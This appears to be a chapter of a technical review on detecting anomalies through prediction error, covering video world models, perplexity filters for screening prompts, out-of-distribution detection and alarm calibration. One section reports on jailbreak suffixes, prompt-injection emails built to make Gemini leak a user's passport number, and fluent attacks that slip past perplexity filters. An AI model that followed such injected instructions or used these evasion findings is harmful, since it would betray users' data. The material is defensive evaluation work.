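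When several futures are possible, a large prediction error may not mean anything is wrong. For example, a drone flying around a building can't predict what is behind it. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks flight paths by comparing each predicted view with a picture of the destination. The model also predicts the directions in which the view could plausibly vary, and the score ignores any difference along them. If only the first direction is uncertain, a difference of (3, 1) scores 1² = 1 and a difference of (1, 3) scores 3² = 9, although both are equally long. This consistently improved the ranking of paths. An alarm could use the same correction, but it would then miss any real anomaly in an uncertain direction.

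### Surprise at impossible events

Some researchers make the stronger claim that prediction error shows whether a model has learned how objects behave. They borrow a method from developmental psychology called violation of expectation, which relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that shouldn't happen, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Researchers show a model two videos that differ only in such an event, and the model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one.

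*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a model trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA receives no actions as input, so the earlier frames are its only context. Given pairs of videos in which one was physically impossible, it picked the impossible one in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video scored above 70% on IntPhys.

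These results are good evidence that the error contains some physical information, since nobody trained the model for the task. V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but it did not clearly beat untrained networks on tests of solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property, although using a fixed number lowered V-JEPA's results only slightly.

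Detecting an impossible event is harder for an alarm than in this test, because an alarm has no matching video for comparison. In the IntPhys videos about vanishing objects, the impossible event raised the average error by about 0.008, while the error varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, an impossible video would have a higher average error than an unrelated possible one only about 65% of the time. Using the highest error in each video instead of the average would raise this to about 86%, because a busy background then matters less. However, physically possible events, such as an object coming into view, also cause peaks in the error.

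Later tests on a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), weakened the case. The benchmark has realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the old benchmark to 53.8% on the new one, and its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%. People scored 96.4%. Both benchmarks arrange videos in sets of four, where a motion possible in one pair is impossible in the other. For example, a ball can roll straight on along a clear path, but not if a brick is in the way. A score that was always higher for one kind of motion would therefore rank only half the pairs correctly.

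*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tests whether V-JEPA's error reflects physics or only unusual patterns of movement. A teleporting object breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves across the screen in a way that ordinary videos almost never show. The researchers flipped videos left to right, which keeps the physics plausible, and flipped them upside down or played them backwards, which makes gravity or momentum look wrong. All three changes preserve the statistics of motion. On GRASP, the error rose for the upside-down and backward videos but not for the mirrored ones, as it should if it reflects physics. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had done best, it rose for the mirrored ones instead.

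### A ball above a platform or a gap

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) is the most direct test of whether prediction error could work as an alarm for impossible events. The researchers rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or one with a gap, then either stopping at the platform's height or continuing to fall. Stopping is physically possible only on the solid platform, and continuing to fall is possible only over the gap.

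They made 256 configurations with different ball sizes, positions, colours and cameras. Each configuration had all four outcomes, and each outcome had three versions: the original colours, a hue shift throughout the clip, and the same shift starting partway through. This gave 3,072 four-second clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip, and the score was its average error in predicting the remaining three.

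The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The impossible clips therefore had a higher error than the possible ones over the gap, by 0.0069, but a lower error on the solid platform, by 0.0067. The same reversal appeared when the hue was shifted throughout.

Hristov and colleagues then chose one threshold using 24 other configurations and applied it unchanged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips that the detector accepts and the share of impossible clips that it flags. The table gives the results for the original colours.

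| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 0.882 |
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 0.083 |
| Average | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 0.499 |

The detector flagged every ball that landed normally on the platform. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because an AUROC of 0.083 means the ranking is almost completely backwards. Reversing the score would correct the results for the platform but make them wrong for the gap. A researcher who tested only gaps would have found an AUROC of 0.882 and might have concluded that the model recognises impossible events.

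The test used one simple simulated scene, and the platform and the gap also differ in their shadows and in how much of the ball they hide, so the result does not prove that V-JEPA 2 has learned nothing about support. It also doesn't contradict the 98% that Garrido and colleagues found, since IntPhys has different scenes and they adjusted the context to suit each property. But users can't readjust an alarm for each event, so the test with a fixed threshold is closer to real use.

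### Six checks for a surprise score

The ball experiment covers the last two of six checks that Hristov and colleagues propose. The others use different videos and models. Together they make a procedure that a builder can apply to any surprise score:

1. Train a linear classifier on the representations, then test it on new scenes. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2's representations allowed 57.9% accuracy in telling possible from impossible events, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that had to identify which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received was right 97.7% of the time.
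2. Measure how far the representation moves when the appearance changes and when the physics changes. In V-JEPA 2's final layer, a change of hue moved it by 8% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, and an impossible event moved it by only 2%.
3. Keep the outcome the same and give the predictor the wrong action. The error should rise, and it did for all three action-based models that they tested.
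4. Change the colours without changing the events, or replace the clip with a single repeated frame. Neither should have much effect on a score that measures physical surprise. In 192 videos of objects interacting, repeated frames had a higher average error than the real clips, and shifting the hue throughout lowered the error.
5. Compare normal and abnormal events separately in every condition. The abnormal ones should score higher each time, which failed on the solid platform.
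6. Fix a threshold on one set of scenes, apply it to new ones, and count the false alarms and misses.

In the third check, an error that rises with the wrong action shows only that the model uses the action. Other changes may raise the error more. In a simulated block-pushing task, a wrong action raised the error of DINO-WM, one of the three models, by 0.003, while a sudden change of hue raised it by 0.050. Objects don't normally change colour suddenly, so such a change is arguably a real anomaly. A colour that stays the same throughout the clip is therefore a fairer test of whether the score depends on appearance.

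Only the last two checks test the decision an alarm has to make, and both need examples of the abnormal event. For a robot arm that might jam, the builder could record the arm both jammed and free, at high and low speed. If the free arm scores higher at high speed than the jammed arm does at low speed, any single threshold low enough to catch slow jams will also flag normal fast movements.

### Information that the error loses

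A representation can contain the information an alarm needs even when the prediction error isn't noticeably higher. Like Mahalanobis distance, the error adds up differences across the whole representation. A classifier trained on labelled examples can instead learn which numbers matter. Suppose a representation has 1,000 numbers, each with a typical error of 0.5, and an impossible event doubles the error in five of them. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, a change that the ordinary variation between scenes would easily hide. A classifier that used only those five numbers could still detect the event. Balachandran found a similar gap for unfamiliar inputs when comparing detectors with an oracle.

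Hristov and colleagues also tested whether movements of the representation explain changes in the error. They first predicted the difference in error between impossible and possible clips from the type of scene and simple measures of the image and its motion, which explained about 77.1% of the variation. Adding the distance between the representations of the two clips raised this to 77.4%, a gain that could not be distinguished from chance. So a builder who sees an event move the representation still has to check whether it raises the error.

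If labelled examples of the fault exist, a classifier trained on the representations is worth trying first, although this approach scored only 57.9% on IntPhys 2, which is too low to be useful. Without examples, the prediction error can still show when a robot's predictions have become worse than usual, which is a more modest alarm. Domberg and Schildbach compared each robot's error with its own recent errors, which cancelled out much of the scene's difficulty, as comparing paired videos does. That comparison can fail when the surroundings change. For example, a delivery robot that moves from an empty corridor into a crowded lobby could set off the alarm when nothing is wrong.

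## Using perplexity to screen prompts to language models

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it, so measuring its prediction error on a prompt takes little computation. Developers have used this error to look for prompts meant to manipulate the model. It can also help show that a translation or summarization model can't handle a document.

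### Averages and windows

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. For a text x of T tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

with natural logarithms. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens would have a perplexity of 50. Dividing by T lets a filter compare texts of different lengths, but it also hides short stretches of strange text.

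Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens averaging 3 nats of surprise and 10 tokens of gibberish averaging 9. The total is 150 nats over 30 tokens, an average of 5, so the prompt's perplexity is about 148. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of about 20 and the gibberish about 8,100. If the same 10 tokens were in an email of 1,000 tokens, the email's perplexity would be about 21, and no usable threshold would catch it.

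A windowed filter computes the perplexity of every run of tokens of a fixed length, such as ten, and uses the highest value, which is about 8,100 in both cases. The averaging problem returns if the window is too long, and a 20-token window around the gibberish has a perplexity of only about 400. In a window that is too short, a single unusual word can raise the perplexity sharply. If an unfamiliar surname has 15 nats of surprise and the tokens around it have 3 nats each, a ten-token window containing it has a perplexity of about 67, while a three-token window has about 1,100. Longer texts also contain more windows, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm.

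Perplexity mostly measures how familiar the wording is to the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared the perplexity of statements under the model OLMo with how often their word sequences occurred in its training data, and found a strong correlation. A high score therefore suggests that the wording was rare in training, regardless of the writer's intent.

### The first filters

In 2023, researchers showed that adding computer-generated near-gibberish to a request could make chatbots answer when they would normally refuse. Such text is an obvious target for a perplexity filter. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 1,400 of these prompts with GPT-2, a small older model, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

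However, some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts in the study had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. One-word replies such as "yes" and "continue" sometimes had no perplexity, because there was no earlier token to predict them from. These replies make sense within a conversation, so it would be fairer to score each message given the previous ones.

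This is why Alon and Kamfonas added length as a second feature. The attack prompts were fairly long, since each contained a full request plus the added string, and high perplexity is less likely to arise by chance in a long prompt than in a short one. As an invented example, suppose the surprise of ordinary tokens averages 4 nats with a standard deviation of 3. A perplexity above 1,000 requires an average above 6.9 nats. If tokens vary independently and the averages are roughly Gaussian, about 2.6% of ordinary four-token messages would exceed this threshold, but practically no ordinary 100-token message would.

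A classifier trained on perplexity and length reached an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone (F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to catching attacks). The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written ones, which were in fluent English. The same program produced the machine-generated prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier's detection rate on them doesn't show how well it would recognise gibberish from another source.

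In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters on five chat models, one scoring the whole prompt and the other scoring it in ten-token windows. Both caught practically all attacks of the same kind. When they adapted the attack to evade filtering, nearly all the new prompts passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The adapted prompts were also much less effective.

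Both filters also raised false alarms. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16.2% across the five models. Jain and colleagues had set the threshold at the highest score among plainly worded harmful requests, so the procedure did not limit false alarms on ordinary prompts. They concluded that refusing about one legitimate request in ten would be untenable.

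A later paper, *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, presents a detector that evaluates individual tokens instead of averaging over the prompt. Its results could show a reviewer which part of a long prompt caused the alarm.

### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

An assistant that reads a user's email may follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a message, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested several defences against emails designed to make Gemini send a user's passport number to an outsider.

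Their perplexity filter scored only the retrieved email, because an outsider could control that part. They set the threshold using 1,000 spam emails that contained no such instructions, allowing a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Three automated methods generated the hostile texts; one produces near-gibberish and the other two produce ordinary sentences. The table shows the share of these texts that the filter detected on two versions of Gemini 1.5.

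| Hostile text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Near-gibberish (Beam Search) | 75% | 69% |
| Fluent (Actor Critic) | 0% | 0% |
| Fluent (TAP) | 0% | 0% |

The filter did better on near-gibberish developed against another Google model, Gemma, catching 90% with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. A window of 20 tokens worked best of the lengths tested, catching 81% with no false alarms and about 90% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. These percentages may be based on few examples. In later tests on Gemini 2.0, each method produced fewer than 20 hostile texts, so if the earlier tests were similarly small, the gap between 69% and 75% could be due to a single text.

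The zeros are easier to interpret because fluent instructions cause no spike in perplexity. A shorter window or slightly lower threshold would therefore not help much. On Gemini 2.0, the strongest attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter set to a 1% false alarm rate, which Shi and colleagues already consider high.

That rate also applies only to emails like the ones used to set the threshold. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold and window length may not suit every topic. A programmer whose emails are full of error messages could get far more false alarms than expected from the spam emails.

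For comparison, they also asked Gemini itself whether each email contained an injection. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified at least 98.7% of the hostile texts from every method, with 2% false alarms. The smaller Flash model identified 65% to 88%, with no false alarms. But detection depended heavily on how the question described an injection, ranging from 23% to 82% across three descriptions.

### An audit with fluent prompts

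In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested a perplexity filter with a ten-token window on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. They collected 100 fluent examples from more than 40 public sources, ran them on six openly available models and applied the filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

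Pratap and colleagues report that the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below that of ordinary prompts. If so, a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most ordinary prompts. The models' training mattered much more than the filter. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, and nearly all the successful jailbreaks were against the other two.

The filter flagged none of the audit's 3,000 records, but these contain only 100 different prompts, so the audit is weaker evidence than the number of records might suggest. It also included no near-gibberish to confirm that the filter was working as configured, and did not measure false alarms on harmless prompts. But it agrees with the two earlier results on fluent attacks, the 23 human-written prompts that Alon and Kamfonas missed and the zeros for Gemini. A filter based on wording cannot detect a harmful request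 that is worded normally.

### Unfamiliar languages and dialects

A perplexity filter is likely to raise more false alarms for people who write in ways that were rare in the model's training data. Alon and Kamfonas list words from other languages among the causes of high scores. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect AI-written text, notes that GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and gives weaker and less stable probabilities for other languages. Its detector did worse on multilingual text when GPT-2 replaced a model trained on more varied data.

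The size of this effect in prompt screening is unclear because none of the filter tests above includes false alarm rates for rarer languages or dialects. Even a small difference in surprise could raise the false alarm rate a lot. As an invented example, suppose the average surprise of standard English prompts is Gaussian, with mean 3.5 nats and standard deviation 0.6, and the builder sets a threshold of 4.9 for a false alarm rate of 1%. If a dialect raises the mean by 0.6 nats, the false alarm rate for its speakers is about 9%. If they write 5% of the prompts, the overall rate rises only to 1.4%, so the builder has to measure each group separately to notice the problem, as with children's X-rays.

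Setting a separate threshold for each language would even out false alarm rates across languages, if the system can identify the language and has enough normal examples in it. The filter might catch fewer attacks in languages with higher thresholds, because separate thresholds would not improve the model's predictions.

### Documents a model cannot translate or summarize

An unfamiliar document can also make a model fail when nobody is attacking it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC news in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. When they gave it CNN articles, a common failure was to return "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

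They tested whether perplexity could identify unfamiliar documents. Here they measured the perplexity of the model's output y, given the document x:

PPL(y|x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x))

The perplexity of a generated summary depends on how much probability the model assigns to its own wording. A stock phrase can have low perplexity even if it has nothing to do with the article, which may be one reason the score failed on news from other publishers. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, giving an AUROC of only 0.424.

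Their alternative uses the representations the model computes as it processes a document. It averages the vectors for the document's tokens and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the training documents. It then subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text. This second distance serves the same purpose as the background model in the earlier corrections to likelihood. *AP-OOD* repeats most of these tests with a newer distance score that also uses the model's representations. The table gives the AUROC of each score for several kinds of unfamiliar input.

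| Task and unfamiliar input | Perplexity, 2022 | Relative distance, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Newer distance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.417 | 0.975 |
| Summarizing Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Translating IT text | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.913 | 0.956 |
| Translating medical text | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Translating subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.913 | 0.874 |
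| Translating legal text | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.451 | 0.632 |

Distance did much better than perplexity on summarization in both sets of results, but the translation results conflict sharply. Perplexity was worse than guessing on IT text in 2022 but reached 0.913 in 2026. Both translation models had the same basic design and English–French training data, but the 2022 model trained for 2 million steps and the 2026 one for 100,000. This or another difference in the set-up may explain the conflict, and a builder can't assume that either result will carry over to another model.

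*AP-OOD* offers a reason why perplexity should detect unfamiliar inputs better in translation than in summarization. A source sentence leaves few good choices for each word of its translation, whereas an article has many equally good summaries. Even a good summary therefore has fairly high surprise, which can hide the extra uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar document.

The newer distance score addresses a problem with averaging that also affects perplexity. Suppose every normal text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so a distance computed from the average cannot separate them. The method in *AP-OOD* learns to give some tokens more weight than others, so it can still tell the two kinds apart. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal documents, it let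 through 13% of the unfamiliar ones (the FPR95), compared with 92% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 78% for perplexity.

Nearly every score did poorly on the legal texts. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other collection did. Their model also translated legal text well, so failing to flag it did little harm.

### Choosing which outputs to show

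A translation service may care more about whether an output is good than whether the input is familiar. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Lower perplexity was associated with better summaries of BBC articles (τ = 0.256), but the relationship nearly disappeared for summaries of chat conversations (τ = 0.068).

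Distance, measured on the model's output, was almost useless for ranking summaries of BBC articles (0.053), but it did better than perplexity when the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar documents (0.385 compared with 0.300). Adding together each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores raised the result on the mixed test to 0.415 and kept most of perplexity's advantage on BBC articles. Someone running a summarization service could therefore hide the outputs with the worst combined rank, which takes little extra computation.

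Extending this to general-purpose chatbots is harder. *AP-OOD* lists several obstacles, including secret training data and training text so broad that it is difficult to find anything clearly outside it. A developer whose chatbot has a narrow job, such as answering questions about train tickets, can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting examples of normal prompts for that job.

### Where a perplexity filter helps

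Perplexity works best on text that normally varies little. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies it to computer logs. A language model trained on normal logs scores each new entry given the earlier ones, on the assumption that an intrusion will change the vocabulary, the syntax or the order of events. This assumption is more plausible for logs than for chat messages, because software writes most log entries in fixed formats. It still fails if an intruder uses only ordinary commands in an ordinary order.

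For a chatbot or an email assistant, a windowed filter is a reasonable first check for near-gibberish. The model already computes the probabilities when it processes a prompt, so the filter may add almost no computation. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to another defence instead of refusing them. A second model could, for example, paraphrase the prompt, which tends to break up a gibberish string but usually preserves an ordinary request. A user whose pasted code sets off the filter would then still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one if the paraphrase changed the code. Prompts that pass the filter still need a check based on their meaning, since they will include nearly all the fluent attacks.

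## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their prompt filters using harmful requests, a method that doesn't limit the false alarm rate. A builder who uses normal inputs instead can choose that rate in advance, although the guarantee that the detector will keep to it is limited.

### From a calibration set to a p-value

Suppose the builder scores 999 calibration inputs and flags any new input that scores above the tenth-highest of them. About 1% of normal inputs should then raise an alarm. A conformal p-value turns this rule into a number for each input:

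p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. If 4 of the 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. The detector flags an input when p is at or below a chosen rate α, so it flags this one if α is 1% but not if α is 0.1%.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Suppose the new input is normal and the 1,000 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Then the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its p-value is 0.01 or less only if the score is among the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

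This argument works for any score, including likelihood, reconstruction error and distance, but it requires calibration inputs that were not used to fit the model. Surprise is usually lower on the model's training data, so calibrating on that data would set the threshold too low. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a software package that can add conformal p-values to a detector already in use.

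The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector with random scores would meet it while catching just 1% of bad inputs.

### Unlucky calibration sets and changed inputs

The 1% rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average may be little comfort to a company with one calibration set. The true false alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs and α at 1%, the rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine sets in ten. With 100 inputs and α at 10%, it has roughly a one in twenty chance of exceeding 15%.

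The standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate, as a fraction of the target α, is about 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs. For a 1% target, reducing this fraction to 0.1 takes about 10,000 calibration inputs. Alternatively, the builder can raise the p-values so that the guarantee holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment that Bates and colleagues recommend for small p-values raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

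Neither a larger set nor this correction helps if the stream changes after calibration. For example, a new scanner can shift the scores of normal X-rays, and the old threshold may then flag far too many of them. Consecutive sensor readings are a problem even without such a change, because neighbouring ones resemble each other and so are not exchangeable.

If the builder knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it by weighting each calibration input in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Suppose a hospital calibrates a detector on 900 X-rays of adults and 99 of children, then uses it in a clinic that sees only children. The adult X-rays get a weight of zero, so only 99 calibration inputs remain and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.01. A detector with α set to 0.005 could then no longer flag anything. Weighting also can't correct for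 a new kind of normal input that is missing from the calibration set.

For time series, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes learning the weights as the data change. Its limit on false alarms doesn't require exchangeability, but good weights depend on how far the score distribution has shifted, which is usually unknown.

### Why most alarms can be false

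Suppose a detector screens a million inputs, of which 100 are bad. If it catches 95% of the bad ones and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Catching all 100 bad inputs would add only five correct alarms. To make half the alarms correct, the builder would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500 and still catch 95% of the bad inputs.

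The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common bad inputs are. In an archive where one X-ray in a hundred shows the wrong body part, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security. In its example, a site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught all 20 of those records, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, catching only 70% of them would lower that share to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate.

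Axelsson also cites studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security when Axelsson wrote, but a security officer would probably learn to ignore the system too.

A small calibration set cannot guarantee a low false alarm rate. With 999 calibration inputs, the strictest rule flags only inputs that score higher than all of them, and a normal input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. A million normal inputs would therefore produce about 1,000 false alarms on average.

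### Limiting the share of false alarms

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. In a batch of 1,000 with α at 10%, an input flagged alone needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, but ten inputs flagged together need p-values of at most 0.001. Bates and colleagues prove that the average share of alarms that are false stays at or below α, even though the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

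The procedure may catch nothing if bad inputs are rare. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration inputs, batches of 1,000 and α at 10%. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. If a batch contains ten bad inputs and the score separates them perfectly, the procedure catches all ten. If it contains five, the procedure catches only 3% of them on average, and a better score can't help. With 1,999 calibration inputs, it could catch all five. By the same calculation, the million inputs with 100 bad ones would need about 100,000 calibration inputs.

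Correcting for unlucky calibration sets makes detection even harder. In one simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs, the share of false alarms exceeded its 10% target for 31% of calibration sets. The correction reduced that 31% to 2% or less, but the share of anomalies caught fell from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the share caught fell only from 61% to 48%. Collecting more normal data is therefore often more worthwhile than improving the score.

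### Adding up evidence over time

Several mildly unusual inputs in a row can be stronger evidence than one very unusual input. Fisher's method can combine this evidence by adding up the logarithms of the inputs' p-values. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new p-value will be too small, and adding up the logarithms compounds the error. Bates and colleagues calculate that with a batch three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a 5% target would raise a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

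For a continuous stream, the usual tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total g:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

where e_t is the score at time t, v is its normal average, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when g passes a limit.

Suppose normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, k is 0.5, and the limit is 5. Normal scores lower the total by 0.5 per reading on average, but the formula keeps it from going below zero. If a fault raises the average score to 1, the total grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches the limit after about 10 readings. With independent Gaussian scores, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 readings. A detector that flags any single score above 3 raises false alarms slightly more often, about once in 740 readings, and takes 44 readings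 on average to detect the same fault.

The running total is worse at catching brief anomalies. A single score of 5 would set off the single-reading detector immediately, but it raises a total of zero only to 4.5. A fault that raises the average score by 0.3 may also go unnoticed for a long time, because the allowance of 0.5 is larger than the increase. A builder who expects both sudden and slow faults can run both detectors, with higher alarm thresholds to keep the combined false alarm rate down.

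A running total also adds up any trend in the normal scores. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested CUSUM and seven other detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. CUSUM's average AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, and it wasn't the best detector even for gradual drift. A likely reason is that scores change during a normal landing. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free landings as faulty, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.637 and another detector reached 0.812, although there were no faults to detect. They therefore compared faulty scores with normal ones from the same moment in the landing. A builder can do something similar by letting v vary with the stage of the task.

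Conformal martingales, which Hennhöfer and colleagues describe as a tool for detecting changes, can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream. A conformal martingale tracks the capital of a gambler who bets that p-values will be small. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If each p-value compares an input with all the earlier ones and the inputs are exchangeable, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. However, with this bet the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per normal input, so a long normal period can greatly delay the alarm.

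### Why AUROC can mislead

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9. The table, calculated from the distributions they used, shows the share of anomalies each score catches at several false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 61.3% | 77.4% |
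| 1% | 8.6% | 59.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 46.4% |

Score A does better than score B at a false alarm rate of 50%, which makes up for its poor results at low rates, but a 50% rate is useless in practice. In batches where 5% of inputs were anomalies, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure caught 0.02% of the anomalies with score A and 49.5% with score B.

Similarly, in the lunar lander tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.919 for a stuck engine control, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty readings also flagged 51% of the normal ones. AUROC also doesn't measure delay. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. (Landings with no alarm counted as 334.) Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, which later scores rarely exceeded. A detector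 with an AUROC of 0.839 took only 49 steps.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be perfect even if every normal input scored 0.500 and every OOD input scored 0.501. A tiny drift in the scores would then make any fixed threshold unreliable. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose the area under the threshold curve, which penalises poor separation between the two groups. This is a useful addition, but a builder who has already chosen a threshold can report the results at that threshold. The test should cover several settings because one threshold may not suit them all, as with the video model that flagged every normal landing of a ball.

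### Keeping the test data out of the tuning

Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour distance. Tuning them on the OOD images used for the test makes the results look better than they would be on unknown inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for image detectors, therefore has separate OOD images for tuning. It also requires that any OOD images used in training come from different categories than the test images.

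Using separate images for tuning and testing removes only part of the advantage, because both sets can come from the same source. For tests with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the tuning images come from the TinyImageNet collection, which also supplies some of the test images. Someone tuning a detector for real use rarely has a sample from the same source as the inputs it will receive.

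*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the tuning set could alter the ranking of detectors. It proposes tuning on the normal data alone. The builder leaves out some categories at random, trains a classifier on the rest, and treats the omitted categories as OOD. After repeating this with different categories, the builder chooses the settings that work best on average and applies them to the original classifier.

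The benefit of tuning on omitted categories was largest for detectors with many settings. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, one detector with seven settings detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.518 when tuned on random noise and 0.787 when tuned on omitted categories. For nearest-neighbour distance, which has one setting, the two tuning methods gave almost the same results on CIFAR-10. Tuning on omitted categories was sometimes worse than tuning on the benchmark's own OOD images. It also requires training many extra classifiers (50 for CIFAR-10), which a detector with few settings mostly avoids.

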